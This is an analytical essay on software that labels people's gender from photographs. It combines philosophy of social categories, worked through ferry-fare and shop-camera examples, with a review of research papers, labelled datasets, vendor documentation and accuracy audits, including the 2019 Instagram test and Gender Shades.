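Suppose a ferry company charges women £8 and everyone else £10. At an unstaffed quay, a camera on the ticket machine photographs each customer, an image service returns a gender label, and the machine charges £8 if the label is "Female".

The company has authority over its fares and has decided which price goes with which label. The label binds customers because they cannot board without a ticket or buy one at the other price. A trans woman whom the service labels "Male" pays £10, and a cisgender man with soft features may be labelled "Female" and pay £8.

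Whether that man is entitled to his cheap ticket depends on one's theory. Kőszeghy (2024), in *Mindless Scrolls*, compares two answers to a similar puzzle, about a couple who marry without meeting the legal requirements. On the philosopher John Searle's theory, the couple are not married, because a rule that the community recognises determines who is. On Ásta's theory they are married, because the official judged them eligible. So the man on the quay has underpaid on Searle's theory but holds a valid £8 ticket on Ásta's. If the crew wave him aboard, Ásta's theory fits the company's behaviour better. If they check passengers against the rule and charge him another £2, Searle's theory fits better.

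Either way, the company has conferred a minor status on its customers, the right to travel at a certain price. Nobody else on the ferry need learn of it, and the trans woman's friends, employer and doctor go on treating her as they did before. The example therefore supports the modest version of the claim but gives little support to the stronger one. The stronger version would have more support if the queues, cabins and toilets all depended on the same label, because a passenger could then do hardly anything on board except as a man or as a woman.

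The label also most resembles an official ruling when nobody will reconsider it. With no staff on the quay, she cannot appeal. A correction button, of the kind Quaresmini and Zanotti propose, would change who decides. If the machine accepted her answer and charged her £8, her answer would determine the fare and the label would be only a suggestion. The company might then have little reason to use the camera. If the machine sent complaints to a clerk instead, the clerk would decide, and she would need to know what evidence the clerk accepts.

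Dong and Wang worry about that rigidity. People can resist each other's expectations about gender and gradually change them, whereas a classifier keeps the same boundary between "male" and "female" until its developer updates it. They cite research on trans people who use gender classifiers to check whether they pass, meaning whether others would see them as the gender they are. These users have to adapt to the software's boundary and cannot change it.

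### A camera that counts passers-by

Suppose a shop mounts a camera over its door. The software labels each passer-by, adds one to a count of men or of women, and deletes the image. The shop has authority only over its own statistics, and the label doesn't change what anyone is allowed to do. An appeal would be pointless, because the shop has made no decision about the individual and keeps no record of them to correct.

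On Ásta's theory, the passer-by gains no new status. Kukla and Lance's account supports the same conclusion, because people hold someone to a set of gender norms only after some public recognition of that person's gender, and the count involves no such recognition. The example is also evidence against the sweeping claim in *Automating Ambiguity*, at least for individuals.

The count could still lead the shop to stock fewer women's coats, leaving women in the neighbourhood with less to choose from. Ásta separates consequences like this from status. Her example is someone so ashamed of having bulimia that they turn down invitations to go hiking and gradually become isolated. The illness has had social consequences, but in her sense nobody has conferred a status on them because of it.

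Small changes would make the shop more like the ferry. Suppose a screen in the window showed handbags to people labelled "Female" and power tools to people labelled "Male". The shop would then be treating people differently because of their labels, in front of others. This would only weakly constrain them, since anyone could still buy either. A door that opened for only one label would constrain people much more. The women-only app Giggle came close to that by running applicants' selfies through gender-recognition software.

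### Vendor, developer or business

Scheuerman and colleagues distinguish three layers: the classification service, the applications that other companies build on it, and the people who encounter those applications. In the ferry example, the vendor chose the two labels and trained the model. A developer wrote the instruction that links "Female" to £8. The ferry company created the women's fare, installed the machine and takes the money.

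The company confers the status, because it has authority over the fare. If it had no women's fare, the vendor's label would make no difference to the customer. Similarly, if a baseball league let a camera system call strikes, the calls would count because the league had adopted them, and the camera's manufacturer could not award a strike by itself.

Ásta's theory also fits the company better than it fits the model. Her conferrers are trying to track something, and she denies that the ball's path simply causes the umpire's call the way a smell causes nausea. A classifier's label, however, does follow mechanically from the pixels. The company is trying to find out who is a woman, and it uses the camera to do so.

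The vendor is more like a firm that prints official forms. The printer cannot grant or refuse anything, but if its form has two boxes, every office that uses the form offers only two choices. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) argues that one cannot separate classification from the group doing it and the pressures of its organisation. The paper is about race, and it notes that social and political movements led several countries to adopt broader racial categories. People can campaign over a census because they know who runs it, but ferry passengers are not the image service's customers and may never learn its name.

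Whoever confers a status is not necessarily to blame when it is a bad one. Microsoft has called for regulation to clarify whether service providers or the companies that build on them are ultimately responsible for misuse, a position that Scheuerman and colleagues note was widely criticised. A vendor that warns customers against consequential uses, as AWS does, has a better defence than one that advertises them. The ferry company can't easily blame the software, since it chose to let the software set its fares.

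### Power without recognised authority

Kőszeghy's main example is harder for Ásta's theory to accommodate than the ferry. On her theory, whoever confers an institutional status needs authority, which depends on other people recognising it. Google had listed Kőszeghy, who was not married, as "Married" for advertising purposes. The company explained that Kőszeghy's activity on its services resembled that of people who had told Google they were married. While Kőszeghy was writing the chapter, the entry switched back and forth between "Married" and "In a Relationship".

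Nobody treated Kőszeghy as married, and probably few people know that the category exists, but it could still affect which advertisements Kőszeghy saw, perhaps for family holidays or joint bank accounts. Kőszeghy concludes that data and code can create a social category without the collective recognition that supports marriage or money. Google's engineers need the technical ability to build the system but, unlike a registrar, don't need the public to accept their authority. Kőszeghy also quotes John Cheney-Lippold's example of a web user whose profile drops from 92 to 88 percent "male" within seconds of moving between sites.

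This describes an advertising profile well but the ferry less well, because people do recognise a ferry company's right to set fares. It also weakens the connection between software categories and gender. Google's "Married" category is not marriage, and being "Female" in an advertising database may mean little more than seeing certain advertisements. The label becomes more serious when someone with authority or standing acts on it, as the ferry company does.

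### Where authority comes from

VanKammen and Rea think that conferral is a problematic explanation even in baseball. If every social status comes from someone with authority or standing, so must the umpire's authority. Major League Baseball grants it, but the league has authority only because players, fans, coaches and umpires accept it, so the explanation is circular. If instead some authority exists without anyone having conferred it, VanKammen and Rea argue, the theory covers too little to keep its original appeal as a general account of social properties.

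This objection does not undermine the ferry example, because passengers will pay what the machine charges whether the company's right to set fares rests on property law, on custom or on something that nobody conferred. The objection matters more to someone who wants conferral to explain every social fact, but Ásta does not claim that it does. She accepts that economic class fits badly, since people's class depends on their relation to the means of production, whatever others take it to be. The effect of the shop's count on its stock of coats seems to be another fact that nobody confers.

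### Whether misgendering is a mistake

A more damaging objection concerns gender itself. If, as conferralism holds, having a gender in some context means that others have conferred it, then a trans woman whom everyone in the room takes for a man has a man's status there. They are not mistaken about her status, because their treatment creates it. *A Buddhist Account of Misgendering* argues that conferralism lacks a robust notion of error, and proposes a repair based on the work of Dharmakīrti, a seventh-century Buddhist philosopher.

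This is a problem for the stronger version of the claim about software. If the ticket machine really made its customer a man during the transaction, she could complain that it treated her badly but not that it got her gender wrong.

Roth (2021), in *The Stability of Social Categories*, looks for a standard of correctness in the base property. Declaring that styrofoam pellets are food does not make them food, because food has to nourish people. Similarly, an umpire can make a bad call because the ball had a path before anyone judged it. This standard is hard to apply to gender because people disagree about the base property. People in a hostile room may be trying to detect the sex on a birth record. By that standard, they have classified the trans woman correctly, and those who call her a woman are wrong. Roth also doubts that people can take a category seriously if, as Ásta allows, its base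 property changes so much between contexts.

Ásta responds by asking which base property people ought to use. For toilets, she favours a person's sincere statement of their gender over the sex assigned to them. She weighs the likely harm to the people she considers most at risk, including trans women and women who have survived sexual assault, and wants evidence to guide the decision. On this account, misgendering means sorting people by a feature that one should not use. Opponents can accept her method but weigh the harms differently.

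Rea (2022), by contrast, argues in *Gender as a Self-Conferred Identity* that people confer their gender on themselves, because their own beliefs and decisions do more to determine it than anyone else's. Conferring a property is different from merely attributing it. Rea's claiming to play the guitar as well as Eddie Van Halen, for example, would not make it true. On this view, the ticket machine falsely attributes a gender to its customer, and the company has still charged her £10 because of it. Most critics of classifiers probably need a view like this, on which a label can be false and still have consequences, though this one relies on a theory of gender that many people reject.

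### When the categories are unjust

Dembroff (2018) argues in *Real Talk on the Metaphysics of Gender* that arguing about who really is a man or a woman is a poor way to decide how to classify people. These arguments usually rely on what Dembroff calls the Real Gender assumption, that one should classify someone as a man only if he really is one, and likewise for every other gender. Opponents of nonbinary recognition use it to argue that, since nonbinary genders do not exist, nobody should classify anyone as nonbinary. The usual reply is that nonbinary genders do exist, but Dembroff instead rejects the assumption.

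Dembroff argues that social categories can be both real and unjust. "Eligible voter" once excluded everyone recorded as female at birth. An official who turned women away applied the category accurately, but the exclusion was still unfair. A society can also wrong people by lacking a category, as the United States did before its law recognised same-sex marriage. Dembroff calls both kinds of injustice ontological oppression and finds both in the dominant gender categories, which marginalise trans men and women and leave no place for nonbinary people. Whether someone fits those categories should therefore not settle how others classify them.

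If Dembroff is right, better software would not solve the problem with the ticket machine. If its label always matched the majority's judgement, the company would be applying the majority's categories more consistently, but the machine would still label nonbinary passengers as men or women.

Dembroff grants that people usually want classifications to follow the facts, as when a chef separates edible plants from poisonous ones. Someone who thinks gender is simply sex will say that sorting men from women also follows the facts. Dembroff answers that even if gender is a natural fact, classifying people by it imposes roles and expectations on them. That is true, but it does not show that the categories are unjust, which is the point in dispute.

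It does give the ferry company a reason to ask what its women's fare is for. If the company wants to make up for women's lower pay, a payslip would be a better guide to a passenger's earnings than a photograph taken on the quay.

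## What research papers, datasets and product documents take gender to be

Vendors of image-recognition services choose the two gender labels that their customers use. Critics say that the people who build these systems share the idea that everyone belongs to one of two genders for life, and that the face shows which. This claim can be checked against what those people write, including research papers, notes that accompany collections of labelled photographs, and manuals for developers.

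### How researchers defined gender

In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) searched the full archives of seven pattern-recognition journals and conferences with a high H-index, a measure of how often a venue's papers are cited. The search found 58 papers from 1995 to 2017 that either studied gender recognition itself or used it to test a more general method. Two journals, *Pattern Recognition* and *Pattern Recognition Letters*, published 33 of them.

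Keyes then read each paper for signs of three ideas that make up what Keyes calls the traditional view of gender. In this view, gender is binary (there are two options), immutable (nobody can change theirs) and physiological (the visible body determines it). People who hold this view do not necessarily follow it in practice. Sociologists have found that people also judge each other's gender from posture, dress and voice, then point to bodily features to justify the judgement.

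| Idea of gender | Papers focused on gender recognition | Papers using it as a test case | All 58 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 92.9% | 96.7% | 94.8% |
| Immutable | 71.4% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Physiological | 82.1% | 40% | 60.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 28 papers that focused on gender and 30 that used it as a test case. Those in the last column correspond to 55, 42 and 35 papers.

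The three figures are not equally reliable. Keyes counted a paper as binary if it defined the task as choosing between man and woman, or if it described only male and female labels without noting that these might leave something out, so the first row nearly restates the definition of the task. A researcher who tests a general method on photographs labelled "male" and "female" counts as treating gender as binary, even if they have never thought about the subject. The result still shows that hardly anyone in the field commented on the two categories.

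The immutability figure depends much more on interpretation. In one paper the researchers looked at an image tagged "female" and wrote "we suspect it is a man in a wig!" Keyes counts this as evidence that they thought gender could not change, since they did not consider that the person might be trans. Other researchers listed gender with age and race as "biological traits", and Keyes infers that they thought a person could not alter any of the three. Both readings are plausible, but a different reader might have sorted these papers differently, and Keyes, the sole author, reports no second coder. Keyes attributes the lower percentage to authors who did not discuss the matter, so the remaining 16 papers are not evidence of a more flexible view.

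The physiological figure is the most informative because it differs so much between the two groups. Specialists in gender recognition usually wrote about the body. Some reported which parts of the face their networks responded to, and others said they wanted to capture "morphological sexual differences" between male and female faces. People testing a general method had less reason to discuss what makes a face male. A few authors relied on grooming instead, observing for example that someone with a goatee is more likely to be male and less likely to wear lipstick. Keyes regards this as another way of reducing gender to something external, which seems harsh for a remark that is true on average. It becomes an error when a system applies the average to a particular person and reports the result as their gender.

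Keyes does not work in pattern recognition and acknowledges that the search may have missed influential papers in more specialised venues. Keyes thinks such papers would be unlikely to change the result because the 58 papers were so uniform. That argument is fair for the binary figure but weaker for the other two. The sample also stops in 2017, and the study does not cover vendors' own documents.

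### Papers that mention trans people

Thieme and colleagues extended the question to 2020, focusing on how researchers write about trans and nonbinary people. They searched Google Scholar and a library catalogue until they had 50 papers published between 2010 and 2020, and two members of the team coded each one. Only seven of the 50 considered trans people. The share across the field may have been even smaller, because the search terms included "transgender" and "non-binary" and so probably found more such papers than a random selection would.

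The seven papers read as though the researchers had not talked to many trans people. Six used "gender transformation" instead of the usual "gender transition". One team defined a transgender person as someone who undergoes this transformation through hormone therapy, which leaves out everyone who transitions without medical treatment. The researchers generally assumed that people transition from one sex to the other with a clear before and after, although many people experience transition as continuing throughout their lives.

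One of the seven papers used gender recognition software to assess facial feminisation surgery, which some trans women have so that others will see them as women. The software identified patients as female in 58.6% of pictures taken before surgery and 93.7% of those taken after. The researchers called this an "objective" improvement. Thieme and colleagues object that this makes software the judge of who is a woman, and that it could put pressure on trans women to meet a standard most of them cannot afford. The percentages measure how closely a patient resembles the women in the training photographs, which she might care about, but not whether the surgery succeeded by her own standards.

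Thieme and colleagues are harshest about the idea of deception. In one paper, researchers wondered whether a cisgender person might take hormones to fool a face recognition system and enter a restricted building or a foreign country. Thieme and colleagues call this an imaginary problem and link it to the stereotype of trans people as deceivers, which lawyers and journalists have used to excuse the killing of trans women.

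They also criticise the search for facial features that stay the same throughout transition, which they think implies a "true" gender underneath. This objection confuses identifying a person with classifying their gender. A system that checks whether a traveller matches an old passport photograph needs features that hormones do not alter, but it can compare the two pictures without classifying the traveller's gender. The matching can still harm people who do not want others to connect them with their earlier life, as Thieme and colleagues also point out.

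Only one of the seven papers discussed nonbinary people at any length. To reduce misgendering, the researchers collected online pictures of celebrities known to be nonbinary and trained a classifier to recognise more than two genders. Thieme and colleagues note that just 36% of these celebrities called themselves "nonbinary", while others preferred terms such as "genderqueer" or "agender", and conclude that the classifier still misgenders people who use those other words. That is a strict standard, since many people use "nonbinary" to cover all of them. A better criticism is that the researchers next proposed placing everyone on a scale from masculine to feminine, although someone who has no gender does not belong anywhere on it, including the middle.

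Since then, more computer vision researchers have written about people outside the two categories. *Gender in Pixels* (Beretta, 2024) reviews papers found through Google Scholar searches in August and December 2023. The searches returned 503 records, and 65 papers remained after Beretta removed duplicates and irrelevant results, some of which used "non-binary" in its mathematical sense. These 65 papers acknowledged gender identities beyond the usual two or questioned the assumption that everyone is cisgender, and their number rose over the years. Beretta describes this as a growing proportion of the field's work, but a proportion can't be calculated from the review because it did not count the field's other papers.

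It is also debatable how much of this work counts as progress. Beretta's list of inclusive practices includes studies of how well software recognises faces that have changed during hormone therapy, but Thieme and colleagues single out this kind of research for criticism.

### Where the two labels come from

Researchers rarely choose new gender categories for each project. Of the 48 papers in Thieme and colleagues' sample that involved testing, 31 used two or more collections of photographs. The same few collections recurred across the sample, with *Labeled Faces in the Wild* appearing in 14 of the 50 papers, *FERET* in 13 and *Adience* in 12. Sharing test photographs lets researchers compare their methods fairly, but it also discourages them from changing the categories, because there would be no agreed answers for scoring a classifier with a third label.

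In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) examined where image databases get their labels. They gathered 277 papers on facial analysis published between 2014 and 2019 and listed every database the papers mentioned. They kept the 92 that were made up of still photographs of people and whose documentation they could find. For each, they recorded whether it included information about race or gender, whether its creators explained where their categories came from, and whether the creators described how they labelled the pictures.

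In 33 of the 92 databases, every photograph had a gender label. Another 25 gave only overall figures for gender or race, such as the percentage of women, and the remaining 34 had neither. Almost all of the 33 used some version of male and female. In one, 5% of the faces were marked "unsure". Another, *PubFig*, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but none for women in general.

Race labels vary more across databases than gender labels do. Of the fifteen databases that labelled each picture by race, one used only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan", another used "White", "Asian", "Black" and "Indian", and a few added "other". Anyone combining these databases would notice that someone had chosen the categories. The gender labels are so similar across databases that it is easy to miss that they were chosen too.

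Creators explained how they had assigned gender for only four of the 33 databases, and justified the categories for only two of those. The missing explanations don't prove carelessness, because the creators of some older databases photographed volunteers in a studio and may have asked them their gender. But a user who finds "M" beside a picture usually can't tell whether it records what the person said or how a stranger thought the person looked.

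*PubFig* had three paid online workers label each picture and kept a label only if all three agreed. This is sensible quality control if every face has a correct label and workers occasionally make mistakes, but it also discards labels for faces whose gender people find hard to judge. A classifier trained on the remaining labels would have fewer androgynous faces to learn from than it needs for use in public.

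The *Pilot Parliaments Benchmark*, a set of photographs of members of parliament, labels each person "male" or "female" based on names, titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", and appearance. It uses these two labels because the systems and benchmarks it was built to evaluate already used them. This was reasonable, since a test needs answers that can be compared with a system's output. But the classifiers have two labels because their training pictures do, and the benchmark has two because the classifiers do, so nobody has to justify the number.

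For its *Diversity in Faces* database, IBM hired people to label the photographs and also ran automatic gender estimation on them, so one system's guesses became part of the data available to train the next. IBM's documentation acknowledged a limitation: the two categories correspond to biological sex, while gender can also have psychological and social meanings. To soften the effect, IBM gave each face a score between 0 and 1, which records how masculine or feminine the face looks more finely than two labels would, but still measures only appearance.

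Trans people appeared in the documentation of only one of the 92 databases. That database contained pictures of people taken at different stages of hormone therapy. Its creators did not label the pictures by gender, and they presented the changes in people's faces as a difficulty for recognition software to overcome.

These databases are mostly academic, and vendors may train their classifiers on private collections, so the study by Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues is a more reliable guide to the field's habits than to any product. Documentation also includes little about the people who made the decisions. *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) examines how technology workers shape the concepts of identity used in computer vision. "Positionality" means a person's social position and the outlook that comes with it. On this approach, the views of the people who build a product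 partly shape how it treats categories such as gender.

*How Data Workers Shape Datasets* (2025) studies the people clients hire to collect and label images. Clients often expect them to work quickly and objectively, almost like machines. Based on interviews and observation, the paper concludes that workers' perspectives affect the data in ways that go beyond right and wrong answers. For gender, the labelling form probably restricts workers more than their own perspectives do. A labeller who recognises a nonbinary celebrity still has to choose "male" or "female" if the client has provided only those two options.

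### Ten services in 2019

Vendors' documents describe the products more directly than academic papers do. In the same 2019 study that showed how image services report probabilities, Scheuerman and colleagues reviewed several dozen commercial services and selected ten, excluding any that did not classify features of the face or body and any without a public demonstration. They read each service's technical documentation and marketing material, then ran stock photographs through the services to see what results they returned.

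| Service | Gender labels for a face | Score returned with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | Male, Female | Yes |
| Betaface | Male, Female | Yes |
| Clarifai | Masculine, Feminine | Yes |
| IBM Watson Visual Recognition | Male, Female | Yes |
| Kairos | M, F | Yes |
| Baseapp DeepSight | Male, Female | No |
| Face++ | Male, Female | No |
| Microsoft Azure | Male, Female | No |
| Google Cloud Vision | None | – |
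| Imagga | None | – |

Eight of the ten services classified gender, and none of the eight offered a third answer or a way to decline. Most used similar names for the output, but Clarifai called its feature "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", words that describe how someone looks. Scheuerman and colleagues thought this wording might signal a move away from treating gender as a biological category.

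IBM's tagging feature, which was separate from its face classifier, contained the closest thing to an explicit theory of gender. IBM arranged its tags in a hierarchy and listed "woman" as "person/female/woman", which classified women as a kind of female person. Many people would agree with that classification, but others dispute it. Developers using the tags would have had little reason to notice that the hierarchy reflected a contested view.

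Clarifai, Kairos, Face++ and Betaface all guessed people's race or ethnicity, but Amazon, Google and IBM did not. The largest American companies could evidently leave an identity characteristic out of a face analysis product, but Amazon and IBM kept gender. Scheuerman and colleagues do not say why, and the reasons could as easily have been legal or commercial as ethical.

Services that used the same two labels could still disagree. IBM's service labelled a photograph of a man in drag female, while Microsoft's labelled it male. Scheuerman and colleagues could not tell whether this was because of the training pictures or because the two companies had built different ideas of gender into their models. Measuring how often the services were wrong requires tests on people whose gender is known.

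### Who has withdrawn the label since

Google's image service attached gendered tags to pictures, although it had no face-based gender classifier. In February 2020 the company told developers that it would stop returning "man" and "woman" and use "person" instead, because a person's gender "cannot be inferred by appearance". Quaresmini and Zanotti later made essentially the same argument in full.

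In June 2020, IBM announced that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. It cited concerns about mass surveillance and racial profiling, so it dropped its gender classifier without deciding whether software should guess gender.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire gender prediction from its face service, together with features that guessed age, emotion, hair and makeup. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers kept it for about a year. Microsoft said such features could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. This argument concerns what customers might do with the labels and would apply even to a classifier that was never wrong, whereas Google's argument concerns whether the labels can be right at all.

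In 2026 Amazon Rekognition's face analysis still returns "Male" or "Female" with a confidence score, as it did in 2019. AWS relies on its disclaimer that the label describes appearance, not gender identity. Google also accepts that a photograph does not reveal a person's gender identity, but it concluded that it should drop gender labels rather than explain them. Amazon's approach works only if developers read the disclaimer and pass it on.

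Clarifai has also kept its wording, and offers a model whose title begins with "Appearance Gender". The evidence for Face++ and Kairos dates from 2019, when both returned binary gender labels. Microsoft did too, but within three years it had announced the end of its version, so the 2019 comparison is a poor guide to what Face++ and Kairos sell today.

Of the four large American companies in that comparison, only Amazon still offers a face-based gender label as a standard feature. Developers who want one have fewer big suppliers than they had in 2019, but the three companies that withdrew gendered features could not make their customers delete the labels they had already stored.

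### From design to use

A service's documentation is good evidence of what output developers can get from it, but poor evidence of how anyone uses that output. If the documentation lists two gender values, developers can't get a third from the service. Amazon advises against using the label for decisions that affect people's rights, but that doesn't show whether any customer has done so.

Keyes found research papers proposing billboards that would advertise cars to men and dresses to women, and systems that would alert an operator when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a bathroom. Keyes reasons that the operator might then demand identification or call the police, which could be dangerous for a trans person. This fear is plausible because people have already called the police on trans people for using bathrooms. But the papers show only that engineers imagined such systems. Most did not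 explain what problem the bathroom monitor was supposed to solve, and in 2018 Keyes described many commercial applications as little more than prototypes.

Keyes found records of actual use in 12 papers from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology, all from 2014 or later. The researchers ran gender classifiers on strangers' photographs, mostly to compare how men and women behave on social media. Most used commercial products, including Face++, and two teams built their own.

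One research team that used a vendor's gender labels supported its results by reporting that the software's average confidence in those labels was about 95%. That figure measures only how strongly the software preferred one label to the other, not how often the label was right.

Another team made a more serious attempt, checking the labels against Twitter users' own profile descriptions. It counted words such as "husband" and "dad" as male, and "wife" and "mom" as female. The software's label matched for 86% of the 2,033 users with a male word and 82% of the 2,433 with a female one. The researchers had no list of words for anyone else, so the check would have left out a user who wrote "agender".

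Researchers could rely on checks that others had published. One group adopted Face++, saying that earlier researchers had shown it to be reliable for gender and race and that other recent projects had already used the method. None of the 12 papers mentioned trans people or described the software's two categories as a limitation, although several had a limitations section.

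## Tests of commercial gender classifiers

Those 12 papers did not establish how often commercial gender labels are right about trans people. Scheuerman and colleagues tested this in the second half of their 2019 study, after reviewing the ten image services. They compared each classifier's label with the gender people gave themselves.

### The true positive rate

Their measure was the true positive rate, the share of people in a group whom a classifier labels correctly:

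$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{people in the group with the correct label}}{\text{everyone in the group}}$$

Amazon's service returned "Female" for 317 of 350 photographs of trans women, a true positive rate of 90.6%.

The rate for trans women is the probability that the software labels a trans woman female. Staff reading a label on a screen need the reverse probability, that someone labelled "Female" is a woman, which statisticians call precision. Precision depends on who walks past the camera as well as on the software, so a laboratory test cannot measure it for a particular shop.

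### 2,450 photographs from Instagram

To learn which words people use for their own gender, Scheuerman and colleagues asked seven queer, trans or nonbinary people they knew and received 24 terms. They favoured terms common on Instagram and dropped ambiguous ones, including "transgender", which both men and women use. That left seven hashtags: #man, #woman, #transman, #transwoman, #nonbinary, #agender and #genderqueer, a word for people whose gender does not fit the usual categories.

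They then collected photographs from Instagram's Recent feed, because its Top feed favours celebrities and other popular accounts. They kept a picture only if it contained exactly one face, at least three quarters of the face was visible, and the image was clear and not heavily filtered. They stopped at 350 pictures for each hashtag.

Five services processed the pictures, but Google's had no gender classifier, so the accuracy figures cover the other four. The team excluded Face++ because they did not want to give pictures of trans people to a company whose terms let it keep the photographs it analysed for its own research. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

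| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 61.7% |
| Clarifai | 95.1% | 98.3% | 77.4% | 76.0% |
| IBM | 98.6% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 71.4% |
| Microsoft | 100.0% | 99.4% | 87.1% | 72.8% |
| Average | 98.3% | 97.6% | 87.3% | 70.5% |

On average, the services mislabelled 2.4% of the men and 29.5% of the trans men. They mislabelled about one in eight of the trans women.

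The services' results differed a good deal, partly, it seems, because each sets the boundary between "male" and "female" in a different place. Amazon's classifier leaned towards "female". It mislabelled 2 women and 16 men, and did badly on trans men. Clarifai's leaned towards "male", mislabelling 17 women and 6 men, and had the worst result for trans women and the best for trans men. Combining the two trans groups cancels out some of these differences. On the combined group, IBM did best with 580 correct labels out of 700 (83%), followed by Microsoft with 80%, Clarifai with 77% and Amazon with 76%.

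Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their classifiers on few trans people, and on a narrower range of male faces than female ones. They could not check, because the training data is private. Differences between the people in the photographs may also explain part of the gap. A hashtag does not show whether someone has taken hormones. If fewer of the trans men than the trans women had changed their appearance, the classifiers would have done worse on the trans men whatever the training data contained.

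A vendor could easily miss these errors. A museum might have 1,000 visitors, of whom 490 are cisgender women, 490 are cisgender men, 5 are trans women, 5 are trans men and 10 are nonbinary. At the average rates in the table, a classifier would label about 968 of them correctly, and the vendor could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. About 20 of the 32 wrong labels would go to cisgender visitors, because they make up 98% of the total. But each cisgender visitor would have only a 2% chance of a wrong label, while every nonbinary visitor would get one.

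### The 0% for nonbinary people

Scheuerman and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0% for #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. They "analytically calculated" this rate instead of counting results, because neither of the two labels is correct for these groups. Anyone could have worked out the same figure from the documentation without collecting images.

The 0% for nonbinary people follows from the list of labels, so a larger sample could not change it, as it could the other results. Citing it beside the 70.5% for trans men as though both were measurements wrongly suggests that the software was designed to recognise nonbinary people and failed.

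For the 1,050 photographs under these three hashtags, the researchers do not report how many people each service labelled male and how many female, how often the services disagreed, or whether the confidence scores were lower than for other people. Low scores would have suggested that a cut-off could catch some of the errors, while high scores would have supported the view that it could not.

### How much could be chance

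Amazon labelled 216 of the 350 trans men correctly. A different 350 would have given a somewhat different number, and a 95% confidence interval gives a range for the rate that allows for this. The usual approximation takes the measured rate, *p*, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error depends on *p* and on the number of photographs, *n*:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.617 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.617 \times 0.383}{350}} = 0.617 \pm 0.051$$

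The interval runs from about 57% to 67%. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The gap between trans men and men in general is too large to be due to chance, because the same calculation for Amazon's result on #man gives 93% to 98%. The ranking of the services is less certain. For trans men, the intervals are about 72% to 80% for Clarifai, 68% to 78% for Microsoft and 67% to 76% for IBM, which overlap so much that the three could easily rank differently in a second sample. Amazon was probably the worst of the four on trans men.

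The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Scheuerman and colleagues do not mention a limit of one picture per user. If some people appear several times, these intervals are too narrow.

### Weaknesses of the 2019 test

The test's biggest advantage is that its ground truth came from hashtags people had attached to their own posts, whereas most earlier tests relied on strangers' impressions. Hashtags are still a rough guide, because a woman may tag a picture of her husband #man, and people add popular tags to attract viewers.

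The researchers point out that the groups also overlap. Many trans men call themselves men and may post under #man. If that group includes some trans men, the true gap between cisgender and trans men is a little wider than the averages suggest. Some people who use #transman are also nonbinary. For someone who used both #transman and #nonbinary, the label "male" would count as correct if the researchers had found the picture through #transman, but any binary label would count as wrong if they had found it through #nonbinary.

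People who post under tags such as #transman have chosen to tell strangers that they are trans. The sample leaves out trans men who never mention it online, including some whom everyone takes for men. A classifier would probably be more accurate on those men. The test therefore estimates how the services handle trans people who are open about it on Instagram, and may overstate the error rate for trans people in general.

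The researchers removed blurred, crowded and partly hidden faces to test the services in ideal conditions. The services would probably be less accurate for everyone on pictures from a camera above a shop door, which captures many blurred and partly hidden faces. The researchers also did not analyse skin tone, which earlier research had linked to errors.

Two slips in the paper affect how people should quote it, though neither changes the main finding. Microsoft's perfect score for #woman is based on only 100 pictures, while every other score is based on 350, and the paper does not explain why. With no errors in 100 pictures, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, so Microsoft's 100.0% is not clearly better than Amazon's 99.4%. The discussion of trans men also calls Microsoft the most accurate service, at 72.8%, and gives the gap between best and worst as 11.1 points. The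 paper's table shows Clarifai at 76.0%, which makes the gap 14.3 points.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known test of gender classifiers, examined whether the services worked equally well on dark and light skin. The researchers assembled the *Pilot Parliaments Benchmark*, a set of photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. In April and May 2017, they tested three services on the photographs. The table gives the share of each group that the services mislabelled.

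| Service | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

IBM's classifier labeled roughly 94 of the 270 darker-skinned women as men. A customer who saw only the overall error rate of 12.1% would not have known how often it misclassified this group.

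The African photographs were often of lower quality than the European ones, which might have caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its parliament had members of every skin type and consistent, high-resolution portraits. The pattern remained, with Microsoft's classifier mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that parliament and none of the other members. Darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training pictures, so they did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors.

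Two headings in this study's results seem to be swapped, which affects comparisons with the 2019 study. For Face++, the paper lists a "true positive rate" of 98.9% for women and a precision of 78.7%. But its error rates imply that Face++ labelled 78.7% of women and 99.3% of men correctly, so it called about 445 women and 5 men female. The precision is therefore 445 out of 450, or 98.9%, and the true positive rate, as defined above, is 78.7%. The well-known error rates are unaffected.

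Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that the benchmark's two labels, which record how annotators perceived each person, do not capture the complexities of gender or address transgender identities. Their study is strong evidence that race affects how well these products work for women, but it provides no evidence about trans people.

### The follow-up and Amazon's reply

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first test, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two services not in the first test did much worse, with Amazon's mislabelling 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%.

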